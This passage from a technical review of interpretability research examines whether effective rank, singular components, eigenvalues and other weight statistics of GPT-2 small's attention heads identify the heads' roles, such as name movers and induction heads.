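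Xu and Angerami also link specialisation to opposite ends of the scale. Xu treats a high effective rank in a head's outputs as the sign of specialisation, because a head that writes nearly the same vector for every input is not responding to content. Angerami looks for a low effective rank in the QK matrix. Both could be right, since a head might select tokens by one narrow criterion and then copy many different things from them, as a name mover does with names. The term "low-rank head" is therefore ambiguous unless the matrix is specified.

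### No component to name

Training settings can also change effective rank with little effect on performance. *Spectral Weight Decay* (2026) describes a 257-million-parameter language model trained with a penalty that encourages low-rank weights. At one strength, the penalty cut the average entropy rank of the weight matrices by a factor of 2.17 but raised the model's prediction error by only 1.1 per cent. A fall in effective rank is therefore weak evidence that a head's role has narrowed.

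An effective rank is the number of equal components that would be as spread out as the actual ones, which may be far from equal. Del Giudice warns against reading the number so literally that one rounds it and keeps that many components. Data can have an effective dimensionality of exactly 2 while varying in three directions, with no plane that describes them well.

Rounding would give poor results for both heads in the first table. Head B has an effective rank of 8 by every measure, and its leading eight-dimensional subspace is well defined. But its eight singular values are equal, so the individual directions are arbitrary and an analyst could not name them. For head A, rounding the participation ratio to 4 would keep the large component and three of the 63 equal ones, with no basis for choosing those three over the other 60. The only gap among head A's 64 components is after the first,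 and none of the measures gives a count of 1.

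## Do the largest components carry the head's role?

In GPT-2 small, a head's largest components often don't carry its known role. Researchers have linked roles to components that rank second, third, seventh or twenty-eighth by size, while the largest component often does something generic, such as directing attention to the first token. There are exceptions, and most of the evidence comes from a few heads on one task. Still, this evidence is more specific than results from deleting a whole range of the spectrum, which can't show what any one component does.

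Most of this evidence comes from three studies, which each choose components differently. Merullo and colleagues compare the weights of two heads, Franco and Crovella break down the attention score for one pair of tokens at a time, and *Beyond Components* trains masks to keep the components that a task needs.

### Components that carry signals between heads

Merullo and colleagues wanted to know which component of an inhibition head a name mover reads. They used the composition score, which Elhage and colleagues had introduced to measure how strongly a later matrix reads what an earlier one writes. The name mover reads this signal through its queries, so the score compares the inhibition head's OV matrix with the name mover's QK matrix. Here ‖·‖_F is the square root of a matrix's energy, and u_k is the direction that component k writes:

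```
whole head:     ‖W_QKᵀ W_OV‖_F / (‖W_QK‖_F ‖W_OV‖_F)
component k:    ‖W_QKᵀ u_k‖ / ‖W_QK‖_F
```

For a single component, the singular value appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so the score depends on the direction the component writes in and not on its size. This makes the score a fair way to check whether the large components are the important ones. A random direction in 768 dimensions would score about 0.036.

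The whole-head score was not much use because heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. This may be because the squared score of a whole head is the average of its components' squared scores, weighted by energy. For example, if one component scored 0.2, the other 63 scored 0.036 and all had equal energy, the head would score only 0.044.

The scores of single components were much clearer. One component of head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average when paired with name mover 9.9, and other heads had similar outliers:

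| Head | Role | Component that stands out | Label in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.6 | Inhibition | 3 | 8.6.2 |
| 8.10 | Inhibition | 2 | 8.10.1 |
| 7.9 | Inhibition | 7 | 7.9.6 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 2 and 3 | 3.0.1 and 3.0.2 |
| 6.6 (Pythia-160M) | Inhibition | 3 | 6.6.2 |

None of these is the head's largest component, although the paper's zero-based labels make 8.10.1 look like one.

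Merullo and colleagues tested whether the model uses these components by setting one singular value of an OV matrix to zero and measuring the inhibition score. The score is name mover 9.9's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first mention of the repeated name. Removing the component that stood out lowered the score by 7 to 14 per cent, except in head 7.3, where it had little effect. The fall is modest, but they changed only one head at a time, so the other inhibition heads could still send the signal.

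A second, more direct test of whether size matters kept only one component in each inhibition head. The average inhibition score was 0.7 in the intact model, 0.3 with only the best-composing components and 0.04 with only the largest. The largest components carry almost none of the signal by themselves. The best-composing ones carry less than half of it, so calling inhibition a one-component role would be an exaggeration.

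They then tested what the signal encodes. In 100 sentences where the correct name came first and 100 where it came second, they replaced the output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction that component 2 writes. Scaling it down made the name mover attend less to the first name, and scaling it up made it attend less to the second, regardless of which was correct. The component therefore encodes position rather than a particular name. Random heads and other components had no such effect.

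Such interventions can mislead because pushing activity along a chosen direction may trigger a pathway the model does not normally use. To check for this, Merullo and colleagues swapped the content of the inhibition channel between nearly identical sentences. The swap removed 97.5 per cent of the model's preference for the correct name but made the model switch to the other name only 35 per cent of the time. The channel is therefore a major part of the mechanism but probably not all of it.

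"Inhibition" may also be too narrow a name. In another task, the prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one, and the model has to supply the missing one. Scaling one component could move the name mover's attention only to the first or last object. Scaling three together, one each from heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, could also move it to the objects in between. This raised accuracy on lists of three objects from 64 to 86 per cent, but Merullo and colleagues chose the scaling using the position of the correct answer, so the result shows what the three components can encode, not how well the model uses them unaided. Together the components seem to represent a position in the list, and a cut-off applied to each head separately would not reveal a unit that spans three heads.

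The method failed for key composition, where the later head reads the signal through its keys. No component of previous-token head 4.11 stood out when the head was paired with induction head 5.5. This may be because a previous-token head has to pass on which of about 50,000 tokens came before, which is too much information for one direction to encode clearly. An inhibition head, by contrast, can signal "first" or "second" along a single direction.

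A high composition score does not establish a role either. The component that composes most strongly with name mover 9.9 is the largest component of head 8.3. Removing it lowers the inhibition score by less than 0.01, and the head never copies the token it attends to. Merullo and colleagues suspect that it marks earlier words that would fit the sentence. After "reading", for example, the head gives about 35 per cent of its attention to a word like "book" and only about 5 per cent to a noun that doesn't suit the verb. But when they used the component to steer the name mover, average attention to the marked word rose only from 9 to 12 per cent, and the effect was inconsistent.

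The approach relied on earlier work that had identified which heads interact. Merullo and colleagues also say they can't cleanly compute query and key composition for models with rotary position encoding. Pythia-160M uses this encoding, so its entry in the table is less reliable than the others.

### Components chosen for each pair of tokens

Franco and Crovella looked at the receiving end and asked which components of a head's QK matrix produce its attention to a particular token. With eight components, their rule of discarding the largest group of contributions that adds up to zero or less might work like this:

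```
contributions    9   6   2   1   0.5   −0.5   −1   −2     total 15
discarded                2   1   0.5   −0.5   −1   −2     total  0
kept             9   6                                    total 15
```

A component's singular value affects how much it contributes, but one with a small singular value can still contribute the most if both tokens align strongly with its read directions.

Across 256 sentences of the indirect object task, the number of components a head used varied with its role. The counts cover only cases where the head "fired", meaning it put more than half its attention on one token. Previous-token head 4.11 mainly used one component, and inhibition head 8.6 used about six. Name mover 9.9 used a larger set, though the same components kept recurring. Duplicate-token head 3.0 used a broad range, which makes sense because a head has to compare two tokens along many directions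 to check that they are identical. When these heads were not firing, a small and equally consistent set of completely different components determined their scores.

No fixed cut on the weights can reproduce this selection. If a head used components 5 and 40 for one pair of tokens and 12 and 60 for another, a rule that keeps the largest components would have to keep the top 60 to cover both pairs, even though each needed only two. The selection still follows a pattern. Twelve components of name mover 9.9 each appeared in at least 100 firings, and the strength of a token along their read directions cleanly separated names from other words. A fixed list of components can therefore work for one role if it is chosen from data.

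To test the selected components, Franco and Crovella traced which earlier heads had written along their read directions. They then subtracted each contribution, or added it a second time. For almost all the connections they tested, subtraction made the model worse at choosing the correct name, and addition made it better. The edits typically changed the length of a token's vector by less than 1 per cent. As a control, they used the same number of components drawn at random from outside the selected set. This can show that the selected components matter more than other singular components, but it doesn't compare them with directions of any other kind.

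Removing the signal only at the input to name mover 9.6 reduced the head's attention to the selected token but unexpectedly increased the model's preference for the correct name. A component can therefore drive a head's attention without helping with the behaviour that the head's label describes.

The cancellation rule also has weaknesses. With contributions of 9, 6 and −6, it would keep only the 9, although removing either of the others would change the score by 6. Franco and Crovella acknowledge that strong negative terms help determine when a head stays inactive, and that the rule may keep too many components. Because the rule uses the raw score, it can also select a component that raises every token's score equally and so has no effect after softmax.

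*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, a later paper by Franco and Crovella (2025), deals with some of these problems and makes the question explicitly causal. In their slides, *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, they define the task as finding the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest subspace those components write to, without which the attention would not have happened. They also measure each token's score relative to the average of the others, which removes anything common to all of them.

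Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use a method called ACC++. It treats the output of each earlier part of the model, along each singular direction, as a separate candidate signal. It then estimates how much each candidate affects the attention weight after softmax, and removes the most influential ones until that weight falls below a threshold. In GPT-2 small, ACC++ traced an average of 154 connections per indirect object sentence, compared with 639 for the 2025 method. Most of the remaining signals used a single singular direction, on three tasks and in three models.

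The results are further evidence that selection has to depend on the input. GPT-2 small uses different signals depending on which name comes first. When Franco and colleagues translated the task into other languages, the models reused many of the same heads, but the signals were often specific to one language. A head can therefore stay in a circuit but rely on different directions for different inputs.

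They also asked a language model to describe each signal from the texts that activated it most, then tested whether a judge matched the description to those texts more often than to random ones. By this undemanding standard, 63 per cent of the signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50 per cent in Pythia-160M and 31 per cent in Gemma-2 2B. Gemma-2 2B is by far the largest of the three, so it would be risky to assume that clear single-direction roles are as common in bigger models.

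### Masks trained on the model's output

*Beyond Components* lets optimisation choose. It gives every singular direction of GPT-2 small's QK, OV and feed-forward matrices a mask between 0 and 1, which multiplies the direction's singular value. Training leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts only the masks to minimise:

```
KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + λ × (sum of the masks)
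```

The first term, the KL divergence, is zero if the masked model makes the same predictions as the original. The second term rewards switching directions off. When a direction in the OV or feed-forward matrices is switched off, its activity is replaced with activity from an altered version of the prompt, so the rest of the model still gets inputs like those it normally gets.

| Task | Directions kept | KL divergence | Exact match | Accuracy, masked / original |
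|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 8.7% | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.70 / 0.79 |
| Greater-than | 4.8% | 0.23 | 0.33 | not given |
| Gendered pronoun | 3.2% | 0.13 | 0.86 | 0.75 / 0.77 |

The masks cover about 37,000 directions, so the small percentage kept for the indirect object task is still about 3,200 directions. That is a substantial reduction, but it leaves a circuit too large for a person to read through.

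The low exact match on the greater-than task may partly reflect the task's many correct answers. The model has to finish a sentence such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13", and any two digits above 14 are correct. If exact match counts how often the two models choose the same answer, a masked model that picked a different valid year would score lower. The KL divergence is almost the same as for the indirect object task, which suggests that the masks preserved the predictions about equally well on both tasks.

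*Beyond Components* reports that the trained masks give a much lower KL divergence than keeping the largest directions or a random selection. This would be the most useful comparison for judging spectral cut-offs, but neither the main text nor the appendix it cites gives the figures, so it is unclear how large the advantage was or whether the methods kept the same number of directions.

The paper's closest look is at the QK matrix of name mover 9.6, where it describes three components:

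| Component | What it responds to | Mask |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first token, 20 to 25 times as strongly as any later one | 0.53 |
| 7 | People (average score +3.5) as opposed to actions (−4.4) | 0.64 |
| 28 | Named people, usually most strongly at their first mention | 0.97 |

The mask values rise as the singular values fall. Keeping only the ten largest components would include the marker for the start of the text and lose component 28, which the task relies on most of the three. In name mover 9.9, component 16 lowers the score of a repeated name by an average of 2.31 compared with its first mention, and component 51 favours names that appear early. Component 6 of a different head, 10.0, favours names and places most consistently.

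These descriptions are less secure than the masks because they come from inspecting scores on example sentences, and the paper acknowledges that it does not establish the causal role of each direction. A mask near zero also doesn't prove that a direction has no role. On the greater-than task, component 26 of head 9.1 gives its highest score to the last two digits of the starting year in 91 per cent of sentences, yet its mask is almost zero. Five other components of the same head also favour those digits, and a penalty on the number of active directions encourages training to drop some of the duplicates.

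Researchers tested this causally for gendered pronouns by replacing the activity along the OV directions that the masks had kept with its average for the opposite gender. This changed 83.5 per cent of "he" predictions to "she" in sentences about men, but only 4.7 per cent of "she" predictions to "he" in sentences about women. Doubling the directions' singular values raised these rates to 100 and 67 per cent. The directions influence the choice of pronoun, but changing most predictions for both genders required signals stronger than the model's own.

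### Why do size and role come apart?

A singular value measures how much a component amplifies its input. A role usually depends on how much the component's output changes between situations that the head has to tell apart. The pronoun directions show how far these can diverge. In this table, the readings are average inputs along each component's read direction, and the change in output is their difference multiplied by the singular value:

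| OV component | Singular value | Reading, "he" sentences | Reading, "she" sentences | Change in output | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of head 11.7 | 22.07 | 0.755 | 0.774 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 1 of head 10.9 | 9.15 | −0.273 | 0.652 | 8.46 | 1.00 |
| 2 of head 9.7 | 8.87 | 0.115 | −0.453 | 5.04 | 1.00 |
| 7 of head 11.8 | 6.52 | 0.134 | −0.412 | 3.56 | 1.00 |

Component 1 of head 11.7 has a singular value more than twice any other in the table, but its reading is nearly the same whichever pronoun is correct, so it can't help the model choose between them. Its top tokens are "herself", "Her" and "her", so an analyst working from the weights would probably call it a female-pronoun component. The largest component can also carry a head's role, as in head 10.9, where it changes more between the two kinds of sentence than any other component in the table.

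The result of ablating a component like the one in head 11.7 depends on the method. Setting the component to zero would remove a steady push towards "her" and might change many predictions, which would make it look important. Replacing its activity with its average would change very little. Only the second test isolates the component's contribution to choosing between pronouns.

In QK matrices, large components often serve attention to the first token. *Beyond Components* gives component 1 this job in name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and also in heads 5.5 and 9.1, which matter for comparing years. Anyone who named these heads from their largest component would give all five the same name. (The paper includes the query and key biases in the matrix, which can change the order, so its component 1 is not necessarily the largest component of the weights alone.)

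A head usually attends to the first token when it has no useful information to move, and Franco and Crovella left these cases out of their analysis. That was sensible for tracing the indirect object task, but the largest components may have most of their effect in these cases. The largest component might well have the most influence on where a head attends over ordinary text and still have little to do with the role the head is named for.

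Some heads also have more than one role. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes one in Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier research had found that this head helps to measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. Across a wider range of text, it also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the parts of long words. The three behaviours form separate clusters in the head's queries, keys and outputs, and account for most of the examples the researchers inspected.

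Such a head has no single role, so it makes little sense to ask whether the largest component carries it. A component's size might reflect how often a behaviour is useful or how high a score it needs, and neither depends on which behaviour an analyst is studying. A mask trained only on years would probably discard whatever the head uses for line breaks. Luger and colleagues also warn that the directions in which a head's activity varies most may have no effect on its attention scores, so finding clusters is only a first step.

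A head with a single role can behave in varied ways. Another head in the same model picks out the answer to multiple-choice questions, but in other texts it attends to a relevant sentiment or speaker. Luger and colleagues tentatively conclude that it has one general role, finding content that the model is about to repeat. The features that mark such content are nearly perpendicular in the residual stream, but the head's key weights map them close together. The tokens nearest to one of this head's read directions could therefore look unrelated even though the head has a single role.

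### Are singular directions the right pieces?

All three studies measure roles in terms of singular components, but a matrix of rank 64 can be written as a sum of 64 rank-one pieces in infinitely many ways. The singular value decomposition is the one in which the read directions are perpendicular to each other, and so are the write directions. The features a head uses need not be perpendicular, and when they overlap, the largest component can be a blend of several features.

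Take a head that should match names with names and places with places. Its QK matrix is W = p pᵀ + q qᵀ, where p and q are the directions for names and places, both of length one, with a cosine of 0.5 between them. The singular values are 1.5 and 0.5. Component 1 reads the average of the two directions, and component 2 reads the difference. A name then gives these scores:

```
                        component 1    component 2    total
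name attends to name       1.125         +0.125        1.25
name attends to place      1.125         −0.125        1.00
```

Component 1 holds 90 per cent of the energy, but it adds the same amount to both scores, so it doesn't change the attention weights after softmax. Component 2 produces the head's entire preference for matching. A 90 per cent cut-off would keep only component 1, which contributes nothing to the role. This problem differs from the instability of nearly equal components, because here one singular value is three times the other and both directions are stable.

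How closely singular vectors match features depends on how the features are arranged. Franco and colleagues analyzed a trained one-head model and proved that the match is exact if the features are spread evenly in all directions. Otherwise, the head's read direction tilts away from features that overlap with the one it detects. They then fixed the features in a toy model at increasing levels of unevenness, up to about the level they had estimated for GPT-2. The average cosine between feature and singular vector stayed above 0.75, which is good alignment but allows an angle of about 40 degrees. If a head has more features to detect than dimensions, the least important features seem to share a component.

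The best evidence for the singular basis is a test on Pythia-160M by Franco and colleagues, in which random rotation removed the concentration of attention scores in a few components. A random basis is a weak comparison, though. Merullo and colleagues cite a stronger one, a single direction that other researchers had optimised for the indirect object task. Swapping activity along that direction changed the model's answer in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent for the inhibition channel. The singular directions came close to this result without any training on the task.

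The choice of basis affects negative findings more than positive ones. If changing one singular component redirects a name mover's attention in a predictable way, the result holds whatever other bases exist. But a role that appears to be spread over 20 components might depend on a single direction that overlaps with all 20. The masks in *Beyond Components* can't find such a direction, because they only strengthen or weaken singular directions and never rotate them.

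## Do other weight statistics identify roles better than rank?

Some weight statistics identify roles better than rank because they use the directions a head reads from and writes to, as well as the sizes of its components. A few can distinguish heads that copy a token from heads that suppress it, which no criterion based on singular values can do. Most are better at narrowing the search than at determining a head's role.

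### Eigenvalues and copying

A head copies if attending to a token makes the model more likely to predict that token. Elhage and colleagues test for this in the token-to-token table W_U W_OV W_E, where W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U the unembedding matrix. An eigenvector of this table is a weighted list of tokens that the table maps to a multiple of itself, and the multiple is its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is positive, the tokens on the list raise each other's predictions. The list might contain plural words, or one word with different capitalisations. A common summary of all the eigenvalues λ is:

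```
copying score = Σλ / Σ|λ|
```

The score is 1 if all eigenvalues are positive and −1 if all are negative. For a random matrix it is near 0, because positive and negative eigenvalues are equally likely. The table is huge, but its non-zero eigenvalues are the same as those of the 64 × 64 matrix W_V W_E W_U W_O, so the score takes little compute to calculate.

Singular values can't replace eigenvalues here because they are never negative. Suppose the vocabulary had only two tokens, A and B, and three heads had these tables, with a column for each attended token and a row for each predicted one:

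| Table (rows) | Singular values | Eigenvalues | Copying score | Attending to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 | raises A |
| (−1, 0), (0, −1) | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | −1 | lowers A |
| (0, 1), (1, 0) | 1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0 | raises B |

One head copies, one suppresses and one swaps, but every retention rule, noise edge and effective rank gives the same result for all three. The heads differ in how each component's read direction relates to its write direction. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of σ_k (u_k · v_k) over the table's components, so a component counts towards copying only to the extent that its write direction aligns with its read direction.

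In a one-layer model without feed-forward layers, Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads were clearly copying by this test, which agreed with their reading of the largest table entries. In a two-layer model, they applied the same test to the part of the QK circuit that runs through an earlier previous-token head. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues for both matching and copying. They had selected these heads for their strong connection to the earlier head, but this did not guarantee positive eigenvalues, because a strong connection could equally have been negative.

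Elhage and colleagues warn that positive eigenvalues show copying only on average. Suppose a table shows how attending to token A or B (columns) changes the logits of A and B (rows). If its rows are (4, −3) and (2, −1), its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so its copying score is 1, the maximum. Yet attending to B lowers the logit of B by 1 and that of A by 3.

Singular values also don't determine the attention pattern. *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry* gives an example with two tokens whose matrix of attention scores is zero except for a 3 on the diagonal. The singular values are 3 and 0 whichever token the 3 belongs to. If it belongs to the first token, the second token's scores are both zero and it divides its attention equally. If it belongs to the second token, that token gives itself 95 per cent of its attention.

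### Testing the table for a named relation

Copying is one of many relations between tokens, and *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (Elhelo and Geva, 2024) tests the same table for 20 of them. For "country to capital", Elhelo and Geva list pairs such as France and Paris, and count how often the capital is among the 10 tokens the head promotes most when it attends to the country. To find suppression, they look at the tokens the head lowers most. They say a head implements a relation if it succeeds on at least 15 per cent of the pairs, a threshold they chose after comparing trained heads with randomly initialised ones.

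These scores predict what heads do on real prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between a head's weight-based score and its actual output was 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals. It was weaker for some relations, including giving a word's last letter (0.36). When Elhelo and Geva removed the heads with the highest country-to-capital scores from Pythia-12B, the model's accuracy on capitals fell from 97 per cent to zero, while removing random heads left it at 95 per cent. Removing the high-scoring heads hardly changed accuracy on unrelated control tasks.

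This is much stronger evidence for a role than any effective rank, and the method doesn't require choosing how many components to keep. It correctly labels the known name movers of GPT-2 small, along with 25 other heads that earlier research had not reported. But the table describes only what a head would write if it attended to a token, and some of those 25 heads may rarely attend to names. The method also can't describe roles that involve position, including much of what inhibition heads do, and it finds fewer roles in early layers.

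### Signs in the QK matrix

Eigenvalues are harder to interpret for the QK matrix than for the OV matrix. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained a one-layer, two-head model that perfectly solved a symbolic version of the indirect object task with six names. One head's output pointed mostly towards the sum of the two names, and the other's towards the correct name minus the incorrect one. The OV eigenvalues fit these roles. The adding head's eigenvalues looked like those of a copying head, while half of the contrasting head's were positive and half were complex with negative real parts.

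The QK eigenvalues were less informative. The contrasting head had a large negative eigenvalue of about −17.5 and a score of −0.65, which Adhikari interprets as strong suppression of attention. The adding head had an eigenvalue of −5.2 and a complex pair, 2.3 ± 1.6i, that nearly cancels it, giving a score of −0.06. But when Adhikari gave all six names the same embedding, the adding head's attention pattern looked unchanged, so it seems to depend on position. The eigenvalues leave out position because Adhikari computed them from the token embeddings alone.

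Counting negative eigenvalues can mislead. O'Desky (2026), in *On attention heads and bilinear forms*, describes Migliarini's analysis of the symmetric part of one GPT-2 head's QK matrix, which is the average of the matrix and its transpose. Migliarini found that 33 of its 64 largest eigenvalues were negative and suggested that the negative eigenvalues explained why the head suppressed attention to matching tokens. O'Desky checked 9,512 heads in 14 models and found that exactly half of the non-zero eigenvalues were negative in every head. This follows from the way heads combine queries and keys, so the count gives no information about a head's role.

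The eigenvalues can still differ in size. When it acts alone, a component with singular value 1 whose two read directions have a cosine of 0.9 contributes eigenvalues of 0.95 and −0.05 to the symmetric part. The component strongly favours pairs of similar tokens, even though it contributes one positive and one negative eigenvalue.

*Fingerprint, Not Blueprint* (Li, 2026) tests most directly whether directions carry information that singular values don't. For each head of GPT-2 small, Li generated random matrices with the same singular values but random directions, so any rank or gap criterion would give the same result for them as for the head. Li then compared how strongly the matrices depended on the order of the two tokens. On at least one of two measures, 141 of the 144 heads differed clearly from their random counterparts, while about 13 at most would do so by chance.

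These signed statistics also correlate with roles. The antisymmetric part in this table is the part of the attention score that changes sign when the two tokens swap places:

| QK statistic in GPT-2 small | Previous-token | Duplicate-token | Induction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive share of the eigenvalues | −0.63 | +0.59 | +0.57 |
| Size of the antisymmetric part | +0.47 | −0.59 | −0.50 |

The pattern makes sense, since matching a token with itself is symmetric and attending to the previous token is not. But duplicate-token and induction heads have nearly the same profile, so an analyst could not use these numbers to tell them apart.

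A role's profile can even reverse between models, so an analyst who learned the previous-token profile from GPT-2 would look for the wrong heads in Llama. Li measured how much of each QK matrix's spectrum is rotational, meaning that its eigenvalues have large imaginary parts. The strongest previous-token heads ranked around the top fifth of all heads in three models with rotary position encoding, but around the bottom quarter in four models with other position schemes.

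Spectral statistics that correlated with a role also did not predict causal importance. Removing the antisymmetric part from induction head 5.1 raised GPT-2's loss on an induction task from 0.21 to 1.77, but none of the statistics predicted which heads would be sensitive to this removal. In Pythia's training checkpoints, the head that became the previous-token head could not be identified from its spectrum before the behaviour appeared.

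### Coupling to rotary position

In November 2026 a more specialised statistic appeared for models with rotary encoding. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, measures how much a head's QK matrix changes with the distance Δ between two tokens. R(Δ) is the rotation for that distance and I is the identity:

```
P(Δ) = W_Qᵀ (R(Δ) − I) W_K

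ρ = average over Δ = 1, 2, 4, 8, … of   energy of P(Δ) / energy of W_Qᵀ W_K
```

Each distance is twice the previous one, up to the model's context length, because the pairs of inner coordinates rotate at very different speeds. Suppose a head uses a single pair and reads both of its coordinates equally. At a distance where the pair has turned by an angle θ, the ratio ρ is 2(1 − cos θ), which is 0.008 at 5 degrees and 2 at 90 degrees. A head that uses a slow pair therefore has a ρ near zero and one that uses a fast pair has a ρ of around 2, although the two heads have identical singular values at distance zero.

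Bento compared ρ with each head's induction score, a measure of how well it attends to the right place in repeated random sequences:

| Model | Rank correlation with induction score | Ten strongest induction heads lie within |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −0.74 | lowest 14% of ρ |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | −0.71 | lowest 7% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.55 | lowest 17% |
| Mistral-7B | −0.59 | lowest 30% |

Bento's explanation is that induction heads match content and so need little information about distance. Li's results support this. In Pythia-410M, removing the directional part of the rotary signal from one previous-token head raised the loss on an induction task from 0.52 to 2.24, so the positional step seems to happen before the induction head acts.

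Bento regards a low ρ as necessary but not sufficient for induction, since ρ measures how much position could affect a head, not what the head does with its inputs. A low ρ is clearly not sufficient. The lowest 30 per cent of Mistral-7B's 1,024 heads is about 307 heads, and other heads that match content, such as duplicate-token heads, would presumably have low values too. But a correlation in four models cannot establish that a low ρ is necessary. If ρ is exactly zero, the head's scores cannot depend on any of the sampled distances, whatever the input, which rules out any role that requires such dependence.

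### Heads that share a subspace

A head's role also depends on which other heads it communicates with. The composition score measures this, and Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes out its square for two whole heads:

```
composition score² = Σ p_k q_l cos² θ_kl
```

Here q_l is the share of the earlier head's energy in its l-th write direction, p_k is the share of the later head's energy in its k-th read direction, and θ_kl is the angle between the two directions. These weights make large components count most. Yamagiwa and colleagues remove the weighting. Their projection kernel adds up the squared cosines between two 64-dimensional subspaces, so it ranges from 0 for perpendicular subspaces to 64 for identical ones. Two random subspaces of this size in a space of GPT-2's width would score about 5.3, and the score would rarely differ from that by more than 0.2.

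Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked all 9,504 pairs of earlier and later heads in GPT-2 small by each measure, and checked how well the top of the ranking picked out the 36 heads with known roles. They report the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect and a random ranking would score about 0.25:

| Weights compared | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Output with query | 0.446 | 0.227 |
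| Output with key | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Output with value | 0.289 | 0.215 |

Ignoring the singular values improved the result in every row, which is further evidence that their size is a poor guide to a head's function. The projection kernel also had the higher average in BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B. However, it is easier to find heads that have some known role than to tell which role each one has. When Yamagiwa and colleagues tested whether similar heads belonged to the same class, the projection kernel scored only 0.047, compared with 0.013 for the composition score, and most of the pairs it ranked highly did not share a class.

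They acknowledge that the measure does not directly identify functions, but it helped them find the function of head 4.7. This head reads from directions that many earlier heads write to, and writes to directions that many later heads read from. They guessed that it passes information along without moving it between tokens, then confirmed from its attention patterns that each token attends mainly to itself.

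Wang keeps the singular values and still recovers known connections. In GPT-2 small, previous-token head 4.11 has the strongest key connection to every induction head. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise finds that induction heads connect more strongly to earlier previous-token heads than other heads in their layers do. Wang then grouped the heads by their connections. One group of 30 heads contained all five induction heads, and disabling it destroyed 94.7 per cent of the model's ability to copy repeated sequences, compared with 1.9 per cent for matched random groups. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8 per cent.

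The group evidently contains helpers that a search for induction heads would miss. But it also contains two of the three main name movers, and Wang chose the group for testing because its function was already known. The connections show which heads work together, but an analyst still has to find out what each one contributes.

### Classes of spectral shape

The proposal to classify heads by the shape of their QK spectra uses no directions. For each head, the method divides the squared singular values by their average and makes a histogram of the results. A clustering algorithm then sorts the histograms into six classes, a number chosen to make the plots readable. In the Qwen3, Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3 models, the average histogram of each class closely fits a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with an adjustable shape parameter α.

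The author suggests checking whether classes with a low α contain heads that write directly to the output and classes with a high α contain heads that gather information, "or vice versa". Nobody yet has a reason to favor either answer, and the author leaves the test for later work.

The classes may also add little new information. A gamma distribution with a mean of 1 has a variance of 1/α, so for a head with 64 components the participation ratio is 64/(1 + 1/α). If the fit is good, α is the participation ratio on another scale. Noise with GPT-2's dimensions would have an α of about 6. The gamma curve may not be special either, since O'Desky found that gamma, lognormal and Weibull curves fitted the eigenvalues of QK matrices in 14 models about equally well.

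## How would each criterion change the role given to the same head?

Depending on the criterion, an analyst could say that a head has one role, that it has three candidate directions, or that it has no low-rank role at all. No published study seems to have run several of these criteria on the same trained heads and compared the resulting roles, so an invented head has to serve as the example. It has the dimensions of a head in GPT-2 small, and its QK matrix has these 64 squared singular values:

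```
40, 6, 3, and sixty-one values of 1

total energy    40 + 6 + 3 + 61 = 110
mean            110 / 64        = 1.72
```

| Criterion | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio between neighbours | 40/6 = 6.7, 6/3 = 2, 3/1 = 3 | 1 |
| Above the mean | threshold 1.72 | 3 |
| Product noise edge, noise level known | 2.04 × 1 = 2.04 | 3 |
| Product noise edge, scaled to total energy | 2.04 × 1.72 = 3.5 | 2 |
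| The same, after removing component 1 | 2.04 × 70/63 = 2.3 | 3 |
| 90 per cent of the energy | 40 + 6 + 3 + 50 = 99 | 53 |
| Stable rank | 110/40 | 2.75 |
| Participation ratio | 110²/(40² + 6² + 3² + 61) | 7.1 |
| Entropy rank, squared values | exp(3.23) | 25 |
| Entropy rank, unsquared values | exp(4.06) | 58 |

The second rule resembles Kaiser's, because the eigenvalues of a correlation matrix have a mean of one. The third assumes the analyst knows that the noise values average 1. If the analyst estimates the noise from the total energy instead, component 1 raises the estimate so much that component 3 falls below the edge. Once the analyst removes all three large components, the edge falls to about 2.04 and no remaining value exceeds it, so the count stops at 3.

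The small components supply 2.61 of the 3.23 units of entropy for the squared values, while component 1 supplies only 0.37.

The flat bulk is a simplification. Sixty-one noise values with a mean of 1 would spread from about 0.38 to 2.04. About four of them would be above 1.72, so the rule based on the mean would keep seven components instead of three. The 90 per cent count would fall from 53 to about 45. The other results would change little or not at all.

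### From a count to a role

Each count suggests a different description of the head, and each description depends on an assumption that the spectrum can't support:

| Components | Likely description | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A head with one role | Components 2 and 3 do nothing worth naming |
| 2 | A main role and a secondary one | Component 3 is noise |
| 3 | A head with three candidate directions | Nothing in the bulk matters |
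| 53 or 58 | A head with no low-rank role | A low-rank role needs most of the energy |

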